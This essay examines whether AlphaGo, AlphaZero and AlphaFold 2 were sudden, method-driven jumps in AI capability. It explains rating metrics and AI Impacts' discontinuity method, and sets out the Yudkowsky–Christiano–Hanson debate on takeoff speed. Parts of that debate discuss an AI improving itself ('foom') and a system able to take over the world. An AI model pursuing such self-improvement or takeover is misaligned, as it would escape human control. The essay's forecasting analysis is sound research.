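# AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 as sudden, method-driven jumps in AI capability

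## Go, protein structure prediction and how a sudden jump is measured

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built the artificial intelligence systems AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 between about 2014 and 2020. AlphaGo played the board game Go and in 2016 beat one of the best players in the world. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, often about as accurately as a laboratory can determine it. Each did much better than most specialists expected at the time. AI forecasters often return to these systems because, in each case, one new method seems to have advanced a field by many years at once. Whether it did depends a good deal on how one measures progress in Go and in protein prediction.

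### Why Go resisted computers

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to capture each other's stones or fence off empty space. The rules take minutes to learn, but eighteen years after a program beat the world chess champion in 1997, the best Go programs still played like strong amateurs.

Go was hard for computers partly because it has so many possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, compared with about 35 and 80 for chess. Raising the number of legal moves to the power of the game length yields roughly 10^360 possible lines of play for Go and 10^124 for chess.

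Nobody can search 10^124 lines either, so a chess program stops after some number of moves and scores the position with a formula. The formula adds up the pieces, then adjusts for pawn structure, king safety and so on. Go had no such formula. All stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group survives, which may depend on a fight elsewhere on the board fifty moves later. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs that learn, no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go, so the programs had to learn the knowledge instead.

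From 2006, programmers could use Monte Carlo tree search to estimate a position's worth without a formula. The method plays the position out to the end many times with fast, partly random moves, takes the share of wins as its estimate, and spends most of its effort on the moves that look best so far. This brought Go programs up to strong amateur level. AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks to it, a policy network that picks out promising moves and a value network that estimates who is winning. The value network was in effect the formula that Go had lacked, although no person had written it.

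### Why a protein's shape is worth predicting

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein can grip, cut, carry or block, so it is useful to biologists studying how the protein works and to chemists designing drugs to fit it. Reading a protein's sequence is cheap, but finding its shape by experiment is slow. Crystallographers have to get the protein to form crystals and then fire X-rays at them, while other researchers image frozen samples with an electron microscope, and a difficult structure can take years. Biologists therefore know far more sequences than shapes, and a program that reliably predicted shape from sequence would close much of the gap.

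The field tests such programs in CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' overview of the 14th round, describes the procedure. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have solved but not yet published, or are about to solve, and send out only the sequences. Research groups typically have three weeks to return their models, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures. Because the answers are not public, nobody can tune a method to them, which makes CASP a cleaner test than most machine learning benchmarks. In the 2020 round, 97 groups from 19 countries tested 215 methods.

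Each round uses new proteins, however, and some are much harder to predict than others. For an easy target, databases already contain the structure of a close relative that a group can use as a template. For the hardest class, which the organisers call free modelling, the databases contain no detectable relative. To compare rounds fairly despite this mix, the organisers plot each round's scores against the difficulty of its targets.

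### The results in order

On 5–9 October 2015 AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional (9 dan is the highest rank). No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap (free stones at the start). DeepMind withheld the result until 27 January 2016, when the paper appeared and Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, announced a match with Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo won that match in Seoul in March 2016 by four games to one. The public saw a program beat Lee about six weeks after learning that one could beat a professional at all. In May 2017 a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, by three games to none.

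The next two programs used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which trained only on games against itself. After three days of training, it won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee. A larger version, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go. The resulting program, AlphaZero, beat Stockfish at chess, Elmo at shogi and, by 60 games to 40, the three-day AlphaGo Zero at Go.

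In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of that program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) named protein folding among the structured problems to which similar techniques might apply. The first AlphaFold had the leading results at CASP13 in 2018. At CASP14 in 2020, the organisers judged AlphaFold 2's models competitive with experiment for about two thirds of the targets.

### What an Elo point and a GDT_TS point are worth

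Go and chess programmers measure strength in Elo ratings. The rating of a single player means nothing alone; the difference between two ratings gives the score that one player should expect against the other, where a win counts 1 and a draw counts a half:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Take AlphaGo Zero, rated 5,185, against AlphaGo Master, rated 4,858. The gap is 327 points, the power of ten comes to about 0.15, and the expected score is 1/1.15, or 87 games in 100. Zero in fact won 89. Equal ratings give 50%, a gap of 200 points gives about 76%, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. (In the AlphaZero paper Silver and colleagues print the formula with the natural exponential where the power of ten should stand. On that version a 200-point gap would be worth only 62%, which does not fit the 75% stated in the AlphaGo Zero paper.)

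The rating scale has weaknesses that matter for any claim about jumps. A clean sweep sets a minimum for the gap between two players but no maximum. A player 1,000 points stronger would win 100 games out of 100 nearly three times in four, so a score of 100–0 does little to distinguish a lead of 1,000 points from one of 2,000. Points also can't be compared between games. *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post on the AlphaZero results, puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human Go players but AlphaZero less than 700 above the best humans at chess. Strong chess players draw most of their games, and draws narrow the rating gaps. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, but that score of 64–36 gives it a lead of only 100 points. The rating of 5,185 comes from a tournament among programs, so it is good evidence that Zero was stronger than Master but weaker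 evidence of how far either was above human players.

For proteins the usual measure is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted backbone over the experimental one and count the share of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within a given distance of its true place. They do this for distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a small atom) and take the average of the four percentages:

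$$\mathrm{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

A model with 30% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 50% within 2, 70% within 4 and 90% within 8 scores 60. The loose distances count as much as the tight ones, so a rough model gets partial credit for placing the chain in about the right region.

The fold, meaning the overall path of the chain, is usually right once the score passes 50. Parts of a model that scores 40 may be good, but a biologist could not rely on its overall shape. At 60, the fold is usually right but much of the detail is wrong. Such a model may help to guess the protein's family, but it will rarely be accurate enough for fitting a drug into a pocket. At 90, the typical error is about 1.5 ångströms, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues treat the backbone of any model scoring above 90 as a match for experiment.

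The bar is a GDT_TS of 90 rather than 100 because experimental structures contain errors too. Near the top of the scale, it is hard to tell whether the prediction or the experiment is wrong. For one low-scoring target in 2020, whose structure came from nuclear magnetic resonance, the best computed models fitted the raw laboratory data better than the published experimental structure did. GDT_TS scores have to level off somewhere above 90 whatever the method, while Elo ratings in Go have no such limit in sight. Moving from 40 to 60 GDT_TS, which turns an unreliable fold into a reliable one, is also a different kind of gain from moving from 70 to 90.

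### Compute for training and compute for play

How well a Go program plays depends on the computation used both in training and during play. Training compute is the total used to produce the system, including all the games it plays against itself. Inference compute is what the finished system uses for one move, one prediction or one answer. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPUs (chips designed for neural networks) to generate self-play games, and 64 newer ones to train the network on them. The Go version trained for 34 hours on 21 million games. In its matches, the finished program ran on a single machine with 4 TPUs.

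Confusing the compute used in training with the compute used during play leads to bad comparisons. AlphaGo Zero played its 100–0 match on 4 TPUs, while its opponent, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, used 48. The newer program needed far less hardware to run, but that figure leaves out the 4.9 million self-play games used to train it. A trained program's strength also depends on the computation it does during play. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues also entered the bare network in the tournament, where it played whichever move it rated highest, without search, and reached 3,055 Elo. The full program, with search and five seconds a move, reached 5,185, and search accounted for the entire difference of more than 2,000 points.

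Published figures usually leave out a further use of computation, the search for a workable design, which includes failed runs and designs that nobody wrote up. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, counts this search separately from training and supposes that it takes much more computation.

### Counting the years

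The same group, AI Impacts, has the most explicit definition of a jump. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. To measure one, the investigators choose a metric, gather its past records, decide on a past rate of progress, and compare each new record with the level expected by then at the old rate.

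In their own example, the last record was set five years ago at 600 units, and records had been rising by 2 units a year. The trend predicts 610 units today, but a new development reaches 800. That is 200 units above the last record, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the result is 95 years early.

A discontinuity of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large. The investigators call it robust if, in their judgement, it clearly breaks from a past trend that was itself well formed, so that the new point lies well outside any plausible continuation. Size and robustness are separate matters: three scattered data points can yield a jump of centuries that deserves no confidence at all. (How often such jumps turn up in the history of technology is a matter of dispute about base rates, and the method does not depend on it.)

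The size of the discontinuity depends heavily on the earlier rate of progress. If records had been rising by 40 units a year instead of 2, the same 800 would have matched the trend exactly. A gain that would be unremarkable in a fast-moving field can therefore count as a very large discontinuity in a slow-moving one.

The measured size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. An exponential curve fitted to data on the British navy's largest ships puts the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, about 400 years ahead of trend. A hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate itself keeps rising, puts it 11 or 13 years ahead. The choice of metric also matters a great deal. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in energy per dollar.

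AI Impacts sets aside firsts when it measures sudden jumps, because any quantity that rises from zero has made infinite progress by its measure. That excludes one popular description of the Fan Hui match, "first program to beat a professional on even terms", which has no earlier rate of progress to compare with. Judging whether AlphaGo was early requires a quantity that earlier programs also had, such as their ratings. Chess has a long series of ratings, from which AI Impacts infers a jump of a little over five years in 2007, too small even for its moderate class.

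### Three questions inside the word "jump"

People who call AlphaGo or AlphaFold 2 a jump often make three claims at once, each of which can be true without the others: that the result departed from the earlier trend, that a new method caused it, and that it is evidence about AI in general.

Judging whether a result was off trend requires data, because surprise is a poor guide. In their 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues write that people had believed a win over a professional was at least a decade away, citing works from 2000, 2002 and 2014. The first two predate Monte Carlo tree search, and a win in 2015 was consistent with a 2002 forecast of at least ten years. Some of the shock in 2016 may have come from forecasts that nobody had updated.

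How far a result exceeds the trend doesn't show whether a new method caused it. AlphaZero's chess method was almost entirely different from Stockfish's, yet its margin was only 100 Elo points. It had learned its evaluation, whereas people had written and tuned Stockfish's, and it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Conversely, a company that spends a hundred times what its predecessors spent on a familiar method may far exceed the trend without a new idea.

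AlphaZero's training method carried over from Go to chess with small changes, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy trained on Go could not have played chess. Some people have argued that playing several games with one system was itself the discontinuity. AI Impacts says it has not investigated this claim, and asks whether anyone had previously put much effort into that metric. If few people had, a large advance on it would be weak evidence about fields where thousands of people are already trying to make progress.

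## The view that a new method can outrun a trend by itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes about the dangers of advanced AI, had been arguing with the economist Robin Hanson since 2008 about how fast AI would advance. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he took DeepMind's new program as evidence for his side. According to the retrospective blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected an AI revolution to unfold over decades or centuries, like the industrial one, in which gears made steam engines possible and steam engines made railways possible. Yudkowsky thought it could happen very fast, because an AI able to improve its own design would get better at improving it, and so on. He called this process "foom".

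The disagreement about speed stemmed from another about what makes a mind capable. Hanson doubted that architecture (the design of a mind or program, as opposed to what it knows) mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised components. Yudkowsky replied that humans seemed to have an architectural improvement over chimpanzees, and that it had mattered a lot. Hanson answered that this had been a one-time gain, because it let people start accumulating culture.

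### What AlphaGo Zero seemed to settle

Over centuries, Go players had developed joseki (standard sequences of moves in the corners), a large body of tactics and a tradition of teaching children from an early age. AlphaGo Zero used none of this and played better than the versions that had started from human games. Its design was also simpler, with one neural network instead of two and no hand-written features. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view, an AI can't improve quickly in many fields at once mainly because someone has to gather human knowledge and build it in. Yudkowsky had said in the debate that "our accumulated skills are crap", and he thought Go had proved him right.

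Yudkowsky slightly overstates how simple the program was. He describes it as built entirely out of neural networks, but it kept the tree search, which added more than 2,000 Elo points. The result shows that a program could do without the human games, which is enough for his argument. It doesn't show that dropping them made the program stronger, because DeepMind changed several things at once.

A single laboratory had also pulled far ahead of everyone else. Hanson, again in Yudkowsky's telling, pictured many companies making components for one another, so that none could get far ahead alone. Yudkowsky gave two possible reasons why others could not quickly copy AlphaGo Zero: Google had TPUs that outsiders could not generally get, or DeepMind was unusually good at making existing ideas work, such as residual networks (deep networks that are easier to train because each block only adds a correction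 to its input). He wrote that it might be both.

If DeepMind led because of its skill, that supports the claim that method caused the jump in capability, but a lead that came from its chips was at least partly a lead in compute.

Progress was also fast. Two years after a program first beat a professional, DeepMind's programs were so far above human level that, as Yudkowsky put it, the company was no longer really bothering with Go. None of this involved self-improvement in his sense. AlphaGo Zero got stronger by playing itself, but DeepMind's researchers designed its learning algorithm and network, and they made the changes from one version to the next. Yudkowsky's 2008 case rested mostly on an AI that would make such changes itself, but the progress in Go suggested that ordinary engineering could produce a jump that looked fairly similar.

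By 2021 he was calling this his own mistake. He said he had concentrated on an interesting way for AI to improve quickly and had missed a more boring one, such as using 10,000 TPUs on a problem and making progress. That example counts against crediting the method alone.

Yudkowsky did not foresee AlphaGo either, and he admits that he lost money betting against the speed of its gains. He still counts the result in his favour because reality turned out more extreme than his position, and further still from Hanson's. This reasoning is fair in principle. If an event had a 20% chance under one theory and a 5% chance under another, its occurrence favours the first by four to one, even though it was unlikely under both. But neither man had given a probability for Go in 2008, so how much the result favours Yudkowsky is subjective.

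### Old parts, new result

Yudkowsky returned to AlphaGo in September 2021, in a long written exchange with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano attributes most of the surprise at AlphaGo to how little anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind. He had argued that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one, and will already have transformed the world. Yudkowsky agreed that the slightly worse AI will come first, but said it doesn't follow that it will already have transformed the world.

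Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a short page of notes, quotes the central passage, in which Yudkowsky argues that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights behind a later one need not have 95% of the later one's ability. His example is AlphaGo. People already knew how to multiply large arrays of numbers, build networks from simple units and train them on TPUs. Compared with all that, AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology, yet it broke the trend in Go. Its technical ancestors are easy to list, but their playing strength would not form a smooth line on a graph.

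He was separating three things that people tend to run together: the technology, what it can do, and what effect it has on the world. Any of them can move smoothly while the next one jumps. Chimpanzees, by his reckoning, have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" and nothing like 10% of the human impact. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. (They were gliders and kites, and some of them flew rather well, which shows how much hangs on what one counts as a precursor.)

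His most precise example is a nuclear pile. If each generation of neutrons is on average $k$ times as large as the last, $n$ generations multiply the number of neutrons by $k^n$. A pile with $k = 0.999$ and one with $k = 1.001$ are almost identical in their engineering, but after 10,000 generations the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value in the first and grows about 22,000-fold in the second.

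Yudkowsky used the pile to illustrate an AI that improves itself, where each gain feeds the next. AlphaGo's designers had no such loop, so the example can't explain what happened in Go. A more ordinary mechanism probably fits better, in which some parts are worth little until the last one is in place. Yudkowsky mentioned AI systems that only start to work once somebody finds a particular training trick. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to single projects, but thought it rare at the leading edge of a field, where people have already found the easy gains.

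Published match results also can't show whether Go strength jumped inside DeepMind as well. Issawiki raises this question, and asks how many designs the company tried and how good the second-best attempt was. If a long series of internal versions improved steadily, then smooth precursors did exist, but outsiders never saw them.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could have drawn the right trend line in advance. He could not remember anyone in the field saying publicly, a year before AlphaGo, that AI would beat the professionals next, and he thought people can nearly always find a curve that fits the outcome afterwards. When Christiano described Go progress in handicap stones, Yudkowsky worried that someone had picked the measure with hindsight, since Elo was the obvious choice. Christiano had a good answer to this worry, because the graph he was using dated from 2014.

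### What Yudkowsky says of AlphaFold 2

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold 2 had shocked protein researchers even after the first AlphaFold had already shocked them. He thought one could probably find precedents for all its parts scattered around the field, but that DeepMind had been able to combine them into something that complicated without an example to copy. He said events had refuted Hansonian hopes, including the idea that somebody else would have a system 90% as good before DeepMind built AlphaFold 2.

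He also argued that AlphaFold 2 crossed a threshold. The first AlphaFold foreshadowed it, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. This is plausible, since a model can replace laboratory work only if it scores near the top of the GDT_TS scale. But then part of the jump is in usefulness, and that part would have appeared even if the scores had risen steadily.

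AlphaFold 2 fits Yudkowsky's premise that one laboratory can get far ahead by combining known parts. It doesn't support his premise that accumulated human knowledge is dispensable, because DeepMind trained it on protein structures that experimenters had spent decades working out. Yudkowsky didn't claim much practical effect for AlphaFold 2. He said that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay was bureaucratic.

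### From Go to AI in general

Go is only one task, so Yudkowsky uses human evolution as evidence that a single method can produce sudden gains across many tasks. Natural selection shaped human ancestors to chip handaxes and outwit one another. The same brains later built nuclear plants, although no ancestor had been selected for physics. Evolution adds genes slowly, so the change from a chimpanzee-like ancestor can't have been very large. Yudkowsky concludes that some small change in the design of a mind can bring in a whole range of abilities together, and he sees no reason why AI researchers could not come across a similar one.

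In the scenario he sketched for Christiano, the speed comes from hardware. Somebody fits together the pieces of general intelligence, most of which chimpanzees already have, and gets a working mind. Evolution would need ages to enlarge that mind, but a company could make it 100 times larger by using 100 times as many chips, and could run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast.

Suppose a new method needs a hundredth of the computation that the old one needs to reach some level of ability. If the old method had stayed in use and the computation a dollar buys had doubled every two years, the same gain would have taken about 13 years. With the new method, the gain arrives as soon as somebody runs the program. If the company already owns the chips, this is a compute overhang. If the method is general, the gain arrives in many fields at once.

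The Go results show that a program could beat the best players without human games, that one company could lead by a wide margin, and that two years were enough for this. The claim that a comparable step exists for general reasoning is an extrapolation, and it rests far more on the comparison with chimpanzees than on any board game. The argument also assumes that enough hardware will already be available. AlphaGo Zero is not an obvious example of this, because the 4 TPUs Yudkowsky cites at the start of his post don't include the hardware used for training.

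He concedes that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" and that humans obviously do something that makes them far more general. But he argues that these points support his view. If progress would be slow even after someone found the secret of generality, advancing field by field and depending on a whole market of suppliers, then progress without the secret should be even slower, and in Go it wasn't. This inference is weaker than it sounds. Hanson objects that Go is a single narrow task, and that quick progress on one task is compatible with slow progress on the thousands of tasks that make up an economy.

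The other concession is that Go is a closed system, in which a program can produce all its own experience by playing itself. Yudkowsky answers that it still took people centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. That is true, but the program played 4.9 million games in those three days. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so the program played as many games as about 27 such people would in their lifetimes. This was possible because a computer can play and score a game of Go in moments, whereas drug trials, for example, can't be run nearly that fast.

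Yudkowsky anticipates this defence. He says the real world may hold many facts that are slow to learn however fast one thinks, but people pick up most of them from one another within a few years of schooling, and he asks why an AI could not absorb them at least as quickly. He would like those who rely on the assumption to write it down, so that everyone can watch for evidence against it. That request seems reasonable. An AI that learns from existing text and data does start with much of what people have found out, but it would still have to wait for the results of new experiments.

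### What this view predicts

Christiano complained more than once that Yudkowsky claimed a track record without making predictions that anyone could check. The complaint has some merit. Yudkowsky said he could not have named Go in 2015 as the field about to break its trend, and that he would usually expect a benchmark's trend to continue if it already had two years of data. The two discussed betting on a basket of benchmarks, in which Yudkowsky would expect more upward breaks than Christiano, but they never agreed on terms.

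He did make a few predictions, including that the time between a program first becoming competent at a narrow task and surpassing the best humans would keep getting shorter, as he thought it had from chess to Go. Christiano also expected this to take years rather than decades for most tasks, so only the exact intervals could distinguish their predictions.

They differed more sharply over language models. Christiano expected models like GPT-3 to reach human level mostly by growing larger, with modest adjustments. Yudkowsky expected them to need at least one large architectural change first. Their predictions are hard to score. When Christiano listed possible changes and asked which were large, Yudkowsky found some borderline, and Christiano said that by those standards large changes were arriving more than once a year.

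Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about where the decisive system would come from. Yudkowsky thought it might come from a neglected area of research, with no earlier version that contained 90% of the technology and earned a trillion dollars. Christiano thought this very unlikely, because any line of work that close to transforming the world would already have drawn enormous investment. In November 2021 they discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from far less play than its predecessors, as a test case. Yudkowsky first suggested that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view. One outside estimate put the improvement at about a factor of four. Christiano answered that a fourfold gain in a year was not surprising on a benchmark that few people had worked on and that was already improving quickly.

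Yudkowsky also named some observations that would count against his view. If a company were preparing to build a factory that could copy itself, including its mines and chips, that would mean the world was following Christiano's account. Spending more than $50 billion on a single project to build general AI would be weak evidence for Christiano. Yudkowsky guessed that spending $10 trillion would favour Christiano by about twenty to one.

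## The view that effort and compute explain most of the surprise

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2021 exchange, attributes AlphaGo's jump mainly to how little anyone had spent on Go before DeepMind. In a field with few people and little money, nobody has yet made many of the useful improvements that are possible, so a well-funded newcomer can make years of progress at once. When a field is worth a lot, rivals make each improvement soon after it becomes possible, so the jumps are smaller.

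Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, applied this reasoning to AI as a whole. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the essay revisited some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. His main reason is competition. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, he argues, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have profited from raising half as much to train a weaker AI that would only transform it. Investors therefore have every reason to fund the weaker system first.

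Christiano applies the same reasoning to chimpanzees. Natural selection did not favor apes for their engineering ability, so that ability could rise abruptly as a by-product of something else. Features of human technology that nobody is trying to improve also often change abruptly. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. AI Impacts raises a related doubt about a new mind suddenly getting 100 times as many chips. If extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would probably have been buying it already. Even if Yudkowsky is right that a small design change can make a system capable in many fields at once, people working for profit might still find that change in several steps rather than one.

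### What Christiano says about AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano thought Yudkowsky was greatly overestimating how far AlphaZero had broken the trend in Go. He proposed measuring how fast Elo ratings rose with time or with research spending, and guessed that the earlier curve would roughly continue. To predict AlphaGo Zero, he said, one would mainly need to know how strength depends on spending, because the work had passed from a single programmer to a large team at DeepMind. He thought most reasonable assumptions about that relationship would have given a roughly correct prediction.

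He used the phrase "pull an AlphaGo" for what happens when a large lab takes over the lead in a field from an individual programmer. Even then, he put the jump at only a few years. One of his examples of thin competition was Zen, among the strongest Go programs before AlphaGo, which he said was mostly one programmer's work. (Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had made a related argument from AlphaGo's hardware.)

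Christiano admitted that he did not know in much detail what had happened in board games, and called his claim about the curve more a prediction than an account of the past. Neither man produced a graph of Go strength against spending. Even such a graph might not show how much the new method mattered, because money pays for research as well as chips. If DeepMind spent its money on finding a working combination of networks and search, then effort explains why the advance came when it did, but the method may still account for most of the added strength.

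He said much less about AlphaFold 2. He had no idea what it was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was pretty small. He would be surprised if a research project produced something worth far more than it cost, but even a return of ten times the cost wouldn't surprise him if someone had picked the project because it worked well. This expectation is about economic value, so a rise in GDT_TS can't confirm or refute it. Neglect is also a less obvious explanation for progress on proteins than for progress on Go, since 97 groups entered CASP in 2020. But that count doesn't show how many of them had engineers and chips on DeepMind's scale.

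### A smooth curve and a sudden budget

An invented game can illustrate the general argument. In this game, every doubling of effort, measured as yearly spending on research and computation, adds 100 points to the best program's rating, at every level of play. A few hobbyists have been doubling their effort every two years, so the record has risen by 50 points a year. They were spending $100,000 a year when they set the latest record. Two years later, a company spending $6.4 million a year, which is 64 times as much, or six doublings, beats that record by 600 points. At the old rate, this gain would have taken 12 years instead of two, so the result is 10 years early, just enough for AI Impacts to count it as a moderate discontinuity.

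The return on each doubling never changed. If effort used to double every $T$ years, and somebody multiplies it by $m$ within $t$ years, the result arrives

$$J = T\log_2 m - t$$

years early. In the example this is 2 × 6 − 2 = 10. The 100 points per doubling drop out of the formula, so with smooth returns the size of the jump depends only on how abruptly effort rose. Had the hobbyists been doubling their effort every four months, six doublings would have taken two years anyway, and the company's program would have been exactly on trend.

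Now suppose the company enters a field that already spends $10 billion a year, where everyone shares their results. Its $6.4 million raises total spending by 0.064%, which adds about a tenth of a point. To gain 600 points, it would have to raise the total to $640 billion a year.

The example assumes that returns stay smooth, which Yudkowsky doubts. In a real field, the curve might bend sharply where somebody found a better method, and on a graph of ratings by year this would look the same as the effect of a sudden rise in spending.

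### How often technologies have jumped

If jumps need unusual circumstances, they should be fairly rare. AI Impacts looked for them in 38 trends from about 21 areas, including bridge spans, book production and superconductors. Its researchers chose cases they thought might contain a jump. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a century or more. The researchers judged 14 of the century-or-more jumps to be robust. These 14 occurred in 12 trends and came from ten events.

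These large, robust jumps were rare, averaging about one per thousand years. Nearly a third of the trends had at least one, but many of the trends run for centuries. On average, the jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress, so most of the progress came in other ways.

The researchers looked specifically for jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. That bound is uncertain because they followed some trends for only a short part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest. They also expect the data to contain many small errors. Any rate of jumps per year depends heavily on how many centuries of poor early records one includes.

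Their breakdown by type of measure is more useful to Christiano. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, which people may want without its being the whole point. Thirteen of these had a jump of at least ten years, and 11 had one of at least a century. Another six tracked something closer to what the product was for. Only two of those had a jump of ten years or more, and AI Impacts counts none of a century. (The zero is not quite safe. The group also reports two apparent jumps of over a thousand years in how much cotton one person could clean in a day, though it suspects they come from missing early records.)

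This is roughly what one would expect if people smooth out progress on what they work hardest to improve, though six trends is a small sample. A Go rating seems to belong with those six, since every Go programmer wants to win. A large jump in Go would therefore be more of an exception than a large jump in the size of ships.

### Chess and image recognition

Two of the 38 trends come from AI. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. It takes the rating of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, assumes a straight-line trend and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress on that trend.

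The only irregularity they thought notable was a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress. (This appears to be the jump that AI Impacts elsewhere dates to 2007 and puts at a little over five years.) A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time as the association moved some programs to a faster computer with eight times the memory. Two other rating lists also jumped around then, although their organisers had not changed the hardware. But the average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the others. The new program and the new computer therefore both seem to have contributed a lot, and someone looking only at the Swedish record could easily have credited the program with the whole jump.

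Christiano would expect steady progress in chess because programmers had been competing for decades, and AlphaZero's small margin over Stockfish fits that expectation. But a rating list based on standard hardware is a poor guide to what happens when a rich company enters the field. It would not show a jump like Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion in 1997, because IBM built special hardware for it.

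The other AI case is AlexNet, a neural network that did far better than its rivals in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs label photographs. AI Impacts found that it was not more than ten years ahead of trend, whether measured by the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. But the earlier trend rests on only two years of contest results, which is very little data for estimating a rate of progress. An error rate also can't fall below zero, so if errors were already falling fast, no program could have been ten years early on the plain error rate. AlexNet is therefore weak evidence for smooth progress.

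### Where a field begins and ends

Whether a field is crowded depends on how broadly it is defined. Yudkowsky pointed out that companies were investing billions in better software at the time of AlphaGo, yet no other team of about 15 people with a big company's chips was trying to build a system just like it. By that description, computer Go had almost no competition, although software as a whole had plenty. Similarly, the Wright brothers had few competitors in powered aeroplanes but a great many in transport. After any jump, somebody can define the field narrowly enough that the winner had almost no competitors, and if that is always allowed, no result could count against Christiano's view.

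One possible reply is that progress should be jumpy in narrow fields and smoother in wide ones, where many separate gains average out. But if one narrow advance can outweigh all the others together, the wide field will jump too, and general AI might be such an advance.

It would be better to fix the field and the spending in advance. Christiano came close to doing so in the comments on the exchange. He would not be very surprised if people spent $1 billion a year developing a technology and its profits then went from nothing to $1 billion a year, but he would think it crazy if someone spent $1 billion and then took in $100 billion a year. He also bets that a competitor with a faster-improving approach will usually appear while its product is still slightly worse than the existing one, which would give others some time to notice it before it took the lead.

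### When the money itself jumps

Several of the historical jumps probably came from sudden increases in resources. The United States government paid for the atomic bomb on a wartime scale, and the owners of the *Great Eastern* paid for a much larger ship than anyone else had built. These cases support Christiano's explanation of how jumps arise. They are less reassuring about future jumps, because a sudden rise in spending can still produce a sudden result, and outsiders may learn of both at the same time.

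Christiano answers that large sums are harder to multiply than small ones. A single company can decide to replace one programmer with a large lab. In 2021, he estimated that AI research spending was around $10 billion a year and expected investment to reach trillions. By then, he expected the supply of skilled people to limit further growth more than money would. A newcomer would then be competing with an industry that had already spent trillions on research. He accepted that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

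Yudkowsky accepted for the sake of argument that progress in Go was smooth when plotted against spending. He objected to the further claim that work on general AI would become as crowded as a mature manufacturing industry, because he thought the decisive system might come from a neglected area, as the first atomic pile had within military research. He also thought that even in chipmaking, where rivals invest billions, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had an advantage no one else shared. Christiano largely agreed on this last point, saying that a company could still pull ahead at such levels of investment, though with difficulty. Christiano could therefore be right about AlphaGo and still be wrong about general AI, if investors neglect the area that produces it.

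## The view that narrow successes say little about general systems

In his 2017 reply to Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson agreed that AlphaGo Zero was an impressive Go program and that architecture can contribute a great deal to the performance of such a tool. He did not accept that the program's success was much evidence about whether one AI system could outgrow the rest of the world.

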